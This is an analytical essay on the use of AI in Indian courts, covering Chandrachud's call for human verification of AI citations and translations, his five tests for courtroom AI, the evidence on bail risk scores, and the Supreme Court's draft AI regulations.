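In 2024 Chandrachud proposed audits. By November 2026 he was asking for more, saying that a human must verify every citation, translation and piece of research that AI produces.

A simple calculation supports the later position. Suppose an audit finds that 2% of a tool's citations are false, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all 20 citations in a brief are sound is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 67%, so about 33% of such briefs will contain at least one false citation. Even with an error rate of 0.5%, nearly 10% of them would. To bring the risk below 1%, the tool could make no more than about one error in every 2,000 citations. Because one fake precedent can now invalidate a whole ruling, a tool that an audit finds 98% accurate is far from accurate enough for a judge to use unchecked.

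Real errors probably come in clusters, since a model with little information about a subject will invent several cases at once. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 2%, six bad citations out of six would turn up about once in 16 billion tries, yet it happened at the NCLT. Clustered errors affect fewer briefs than independent errors would, but each affected brief contains more of them. Auditing is still useful for choosing between tools and finding the subjects on which they fail.

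The same demand is harder to meet for translations. Chandrachud aptly compares an unchecked translation to a rumour, since a reader who knows only Telugu cannot tell whether the Telugu text matches the English. If the software drops a "not", the sentence may still read well. A checker must know both languages and some law, and compare the texts line by line. Doing this for the tens of thousands of judgments that the Supreme Court's software has already translated would be an enormous job. Courts could reasonably start with the judgments people rely on most and label the rest as unchecked.

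Human checks can also fail, and signing off AI output without opening the source does not verify it. The Supreme Court of India describes an English case from 2026 in which a junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons accepted an invented quotation from a statute and the supervising partners missed it. When the High Court asked about the quotation, the firm sent a misleading explanation that the software had also written.

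In his speech Chandrachud also called for sovereign legal databases and AI models developed in India. The Supreme Court had made a similar point in May, when it blamed hallucinations on the lack of sovereign models and on algorithms that may be open-source. That diagnosis is mistaken, because an Indian model that predicts text can invent a case as easily as a foreign one. A complete, free database of Indian judgments would help more, because both software and people could check cases against it.

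### The cost of checking

According to Pandit and Zaffar, Surya Kant has said from the bench that AI is adding to the courts' work because staff must now check whether citations are real. The judges in the insolvency case were also concerned about the hardship it would cause if a court had to authenticate every judgment a lawyer cites. Given the backlog, this extra work is a serious objection to Chandrachud's rule.

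Lawyers are supposed to read the cases they cite, so a duty to verify them adds little to a careful lawyer's work. If looking up a citation and its passage takes two minutes, a brief with 20 citations takes 40 minutes. The court could require the lawyer to link each citation to an official copy and mark the passage. It should not accept copies that the lawyer supplies, since the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* produced fake opinions when asked for copies. Ordinary software could then confirm that each judgment exists and contains the quoted words, and staff would handle only the citations that fail.

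Courts could also limit what the tools do. In 2025, England's solicitors' regulator approved Garfield Law, the first law firm there to run on AI, and noted that its system would not be able to propose case law. This restriction removes that source of invented precedents, but it also removes one of the main reasons lawyers want AI.

Surya Kant doesn't propose banning the use of AI. He argued in November that a ban would only lead people to use it secretly, so institutions could not guide or examine its use.

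Judges who use AI for their own research have to check the results themselves, which may use up much of the time saved. But skipping the checks can lose more time than it saves. Looking up the NCLT's six citations would have taken well under an hour. Nobody on either tribunal looked them up, and the bank's application went back to the start after nearly two years and two appeals.

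## Bail scores and the right to a judge's reasons

On 28 November 2026, at the India Law AI Tech Summit in New Delhi, Chandrachud turned his warnings into conditions. Jha reports five tests for AI in the courtroom:

- Humans keep control of judicial decisions.
- Courts do not use AI probability scores where someone's liberty is at stake.
- Courts tell litigants whenever they use AI in their cases.
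- The technology reaches people without digital access.
- Secure systems and sovereign databases, meaning databases under India's own control, protect sensitive court data.

A tool must pass all five tests, and one that "fails any of them" has no place in a courtroom. Prokerala calls them guiding principles and words some more loosely, with "wider access to justice" in place of reaching people without digital access. The label matters because a judge can trade principles off against each other, but not tests. Chandrachud's remark about failing any of them supports Jha's version.

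### Why the reasons must belong to the judge

Chandrachud argues for human control because nobody can hold a language model to account on appeal, and it does not carry a judge's constitutional responsibility. Suppose a trial judge refuses bail because the accused has no fixed address. The accused can take a lease to the High Court and show that the judge was wrong. This works only if the address was the real reason. A language model can write fluent grounds for refusing or granting bail, depending on the request, and its text need not describe how it reached its answer. If the High Court rejects one of those grounds, it still doesn't know why the accused was refused bail.

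Judges in many countries sign drafts written by their law clerks, and appeal courts review the written reasons rather than the judge's thinking. A sceptic could cite both facts against Chandrachud's principle. But a judge can make a clerk's reasons his own by testing them against the file, so the principle depends on whether the judge did that work, which a signature alone cannot prove.

The principle is firmly grounded in Indian law. Article 21 of the Constitution forbids the state to take away a person's life or liberty except by a procedure established by law, and since *Maneka Gandhi v. Union of India* (1978) the Supreme Court has required that procedure to be fair, just and reasonable. Article 14 guarantees equality before the law, and the court reads it as a ban on arbitrary state action. Unless a judge gives reasons, nobody can check whether the procedure was fair or whether similar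 applicants were treated alike. In *Kranti Associates v. Masood Ahmed Khan* (2010), the court called recording reasons virtually a part of due process and refused to accept "rubber-stamp reasons".

Chandrachud applied this duty to bail in *Mahipal v. Rajesh Kumar* (2019). The Rajasthan High Court had granted bail to a man accused of murder, giving little explanation beyond stock phrases about having perused the record and considered the facts and circumstances. Chandrachud set the order aside, holding that open justice requires judges to record the factors behind their decision, whether they grant or refuse bail. The ruling went against the accused, so the duty protects victims' families as well as defendants.

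A bare score is no better as a reason than a stock phrase. But *Mahipal* would not obviously forbid a judge from writing that the accused had missed two earlier hearings, had no local ties and scored 30%. Justifying a complete ban on scores therefore takes a further argument.

### What a 30% risk means

Part of that argument appears in Chandrachud's 2018 dissent on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme. People had to prove their identity to collect food rations, but fingerprint readers sometimes failed to recognise them, and some families went without grain. The majority, which upheld most of the scheme by four votes to one, cited an official accuracy figure of 99.76% and worried that scrapping the scheme would hurt its beneficiaries. Chandrachud answered that people's dignity and rights cannot depend on "algorithms or probabilities".

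The bail case is in one respect harder on the individual, because an accused person cannot disprove a forecast about something that hasn't happened yet, while someone the fingerprint reader rejects can prove who she is with another document.

Suppose a program scores each of 1,000 accused people in a hypothetical group at a 30% risk of absconding. If the score is accurate, about 300 will abscond and 700 will appear for trial, but the score doesn't distinguish between them. A court that refuses bail on the score alone jails all 1,000, needlessly jailing about 700 people to stop about 300 from absconding. Making the score more accurate would not help, because 30% is already the right figure for the group.

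More information would help. Suppose hearings show that 400 people have a 60% risk of absconding, perhaps because they have fled before, and the other 600 have a 10% risk. If the court refuses bail only to the 400, it stops 240 absconders and needlessly jails 160 people, compared with 700 if it refused everyone. Of those released, 60 abscond. Looking at individuals greatly improves the result, although a program with the same facts could have made the same split.

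The harm in the first example comes from the cut-off. If the court jails everyone above 25%, all 1,000 go to jail, but if it jails only those above 35%, all 1,000 go home. Choosing a cut-off means deciding how many needless detentions are justified to prevent one escape, which is a moral and legal question. A higher court can correct a judge's decision on this in a bail order, but if a developer makes the decision in a settings file, the accused may never learn that anyone made a choice. Chandrachud's ban on scores is most persuasive here, though a court could also address this problem by setting the cut-off itself and publishing its reasons.

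### Judges also predict

Indian judges already have to make predictions when they decide bail. The Supreme Court's standard list of bail factors, in *Prasanta Kumar Sarkar v. Ashis Chatterjee* (2010), includes the danger that the accused will abscond and the likelihood of another offence. A judge who writes that the accused is "likely to abscond" has made a prediction without giving a probability, so nobody can easily check how often that judge is right.

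In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied more than 750,000 bail decisions made in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Judges had released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those released later missed a court date. The researchers trained a program on some of the records to predict who would miss court, then tested it on others. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the program ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

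The study counted missed court dates as "crime". It estimated that following the program's ranking could cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing missed dates. The city would have jailed about 153 of every 1,000 defendants instead of 264. If it had kept jailing the same number, it could have had up to 24.7% fewer missed dates. The study also found that such gains were possible while reducing racial disparities in jail.

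Nobody can observe whether a jailed person would have come to court, so these estimates assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. But a judge may have noticed something that the records lack. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues used the near-random assignment of cases to lenient and strict judges. They took the people whom lenient judges had released and used the program to select more of them for jail, until as many were jailed as under the stricter judges. The program's selections still did better than the stricter judges' decisions.

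Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) re-examined New York's decisions under weaker assumptions and found that at least 20% of judges made systematic prediction mistakes. The finding is more modest than the headline figures of 2018 might suggest.

Results from working courts are weaker still. Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that releases rose only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which seeing a risk score did not significantly improve a judge's decisions about cash bail. Replacing the judge with the score would have led to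 worse decisions, although the score came from a points system much simpler than the New York program.

Judges' overrides of the scores may be part of the problem. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

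Bail scores can produce the gains estimated for New York only if judges largely follow them, and a judge who does so gives up much of the control Chandrachud wants to protect. But if a similar result held in India, his ban would keep people in jail whom a program would have released. He has complained that trial judges play safe and refuse bail too often. None of these studies comes from India, and a program trained on Indian police and court records could inherit their bias, so his caution is reasonable for now. It would be harder to defend if a test in India showed that scores led to more releases without more absconding.

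### Two tools and five tests

A transcription service like Adalat AI, which Kerala's trial courts use to record witnesses, doesn't decide anything or score anyone, and the judge can tell the parties that it is running. On security, Global Voices reports that if the tool fails, the Kerala High Court allows only alternatives vetted by its own IT directorate. Whether a start-up's service counts as "sovereign" would depend on where the recordings are stored and who controls them.

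Taken literally, the access test would exclude some of the routine tools that Chandrachud wants most. A printed transcript can help a villager without a smartphone, but that villager never uses the software that checks filings in the registry. Chandrachud presumably has a different and sensible rule in mind, that a tool must not leave such people worse off.

A bail score fails the test that bars probability scores from deciding liberty, but it might pass the other four. A judge could sign the order and tell the accused about the score, a clerk could read out the result to someone with no phone, and the program could run on a secure government server. So it is the specific ban that keeps bail scores out of court, because a general demand for human control wouldn't.

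Its limits are still open to argument. A program might label people "high risk" without giving a number, or report that courts refused bail in 70% of similar cases, which describes judges' decisions rather than the accused. Another might use scores only to recommend release, or to decide who gets a text reminder before a hearing. Even listing, which Chandrachud counts as routine work, affects liberty when software decides whether a judge hears a bail application this week or in a month.

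### The draft regulations

The Supreme Court of India (2026) addressed several of these points in its draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, which its AI Committee published on 3 June. The committee extended the deadline for comments from 20 June to 15 July. An association of Supreme Court advocates urged caution in response, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026).

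The rules were still a draft on 24 November, four days before Chandrachud's speech, according to a Jagran report on how AI is changing Indian courts. They will bind the Supreme Court once the CJI notifies them, and each High Court and the courts below it once that High Court's Chief Justice does. Accused people could therefore be protected from risk scores in one state before they are in another.

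| Chandrachud's test | Draft regulations | Stricter text |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of decisions | AI may only assist, and no ruling may rest solely on its output | Chandrachud's, since he also wants the reasons to be the judge's |
| No probability scores where liberty is at stake | No risk scoring for any purpose in court processes | The draft |
| Tell litigants whenever the court uses AI | Tell parties when a tool "materially assists" and may affect their proceedings | Chandrachud's, on its face |
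| Reach people without digital access | Give "specific attention" to digital divides | Chandrachud's |
| Secure systems and sovereign databases | Layered security, with vendors' systems for sensitive data on court premises or a sovereign cloud | About equal, but the draft has more detail |

The draft's ban on scores settles most of the edge cases above. It applies to categories such as "high risk" as well as numbers, and to scores for the credibility of witnesses. A separate clause prohibits software that predicts the outcome of disputes. The Chief Justice may relax many of the other rules for a particular court or system, but not the ban on scores. The ban is so broad that courts could not use a score even to choose who gets a reminder, which seems a mistake because a reminder doesn't deprive anyone of anything.

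The ban in the regulations also applies only to courts and tribunals, not to the police. If the police used software to score an accused person and an officer then told the judge that the person was likely to flee, the score could influence the bail decision without the court running any software. Chandrachud's wording could cover this case because it applies to matters of personal liberty generally.

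The draft is unclear about which uses of AI must be disclosed. The duty to inform parties applies only to material assistance, but another clause requires a declaration of any AI use that the court initiates. Lawyers and litigants must also declare their AI use, a duty absent from Chandrachud's five tests.

Chandrachud would keep a tool out of the courts until it passes every test, whereas the draft has courts presume in favour of responsible adoption and requires an authority that refuses a tool to record its reasons. The draft does require an impact assessment before approval and an in-house audit at least once a year. But courts may not share code or data with outsiders for an audit off the premises, so a defendant would have to trust the judiciary's assessment of its own software. Someone harmed by a prohibited use can apply for a remedy, but only to the court that used the system.

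### What a signature proves

Victor is a Brazilian system that sorts and screens appeals. SCC Online describes the objection that judges may only be approving a machine's draft. Victor's developers say it only assists clerks, but critics doubt that anyone can clearly separate a human decision from the software's subtle influence on it.

The insolvency case with the six false citations strengthens the objection, because human beings decided it at both levels and put their names to the result. In the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the judges demanded "a human in the loop at every stage" while warning that people seek comfort in delegation. Overloaded judges will be the most tempted to delegate. Kentucky's judges did not simply obey their risk scores, but a judge who receives a score still has to write the order. A fluent draft ruling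 is easier to adopt because the judge only has to sign it.

Chandrachud answers that the judge must take responsibility for the reasons as well as the result. This is the right standard, but his reported remarks don't include a way to tell whether a judge has met it.

The draft regulations deal mainly with accountability. Judges remain solely accountable for decisions they make with AI, and they cannot use its hallucinations or opacity as an excuse. They must treat AI output as advisory and evaluate it independently when it bears on a ruling or a sentence. Unlike Kerala's policy, the regulations do not expressly forbid using AI to draft a judgment. This is not on the list of permitted uses, but a court could allow it with prior written approval.

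The verification rule also has a loophole. The responsible officer must take reasonable care to check AI output, but may skip the check by recording reasons in writing. Under the July ruling, any fabricated precedent voids a decision, so a judge who waived the check and relied on an invented case would follow the regulations and still issue an invalid order. Transcription of court proceedings is safer, because a designated officer must review and certify every transcript.

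Courts could do more to ensure that a judge who signs a ruling has thought about it. A judge could note a provisional result and the main grounds before opening any AI draft, and the court could keep both the note and the draft for an appeal court to compare with the final ruling. If the ruling matched the AI draft word for word, including its mistakes, the High Court would have good evidence that nobody had thought about it. Neither Chandrachud's tests nor the draft regulations include such a rule. It would take up some of the time that AI saves judges, which is probably acceptable in bail cases but excessive for a routine adjournment.

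### Surya Kant on a ban

On 21 November 2026, a week before Chandrachud spoke, CJI Surya Kant said a ban on AI would be neither practicable nor wise. He was speaking about legal education, according to Vamshidhar (2026) in *Blanket Ban On AI In Legal Education Impractical, Says CJI Surya Kant*, so the remark is not a ruling on what judges may do. Hindustan Times reports that he feared a ban would drive AI use underground. That concern applies to courts too.

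His views on judging sound much like Chandrachud's. In August he said that AI can assist judicial reasoning but cannot replace judicial conscience, according to The New Indian Express' *AI can augment reasoning but cannot substitute judicial conscience* (2026). He also made a point close to Chandrachud's objection to bail scores. Jagran reports that he told his audience in Hyderabad that nobody should find a student guilty of cheating on a machine's output alone, because detection software can wrongly flag original work.

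A court can enforce a ban on an official bail score because someone has to buy the software, install it and feed it case files. It cannot easily stop a judge from describing an accused person to a chatbot at home and asking whether the accused is likely to flee. The judge in *Jaswinder Singh* at least disclosed what he had asked ChatGPT. Punishing such disclosure would lead other judges to hide their use of chatbots, and the accused would then have no way to challenge the answers.
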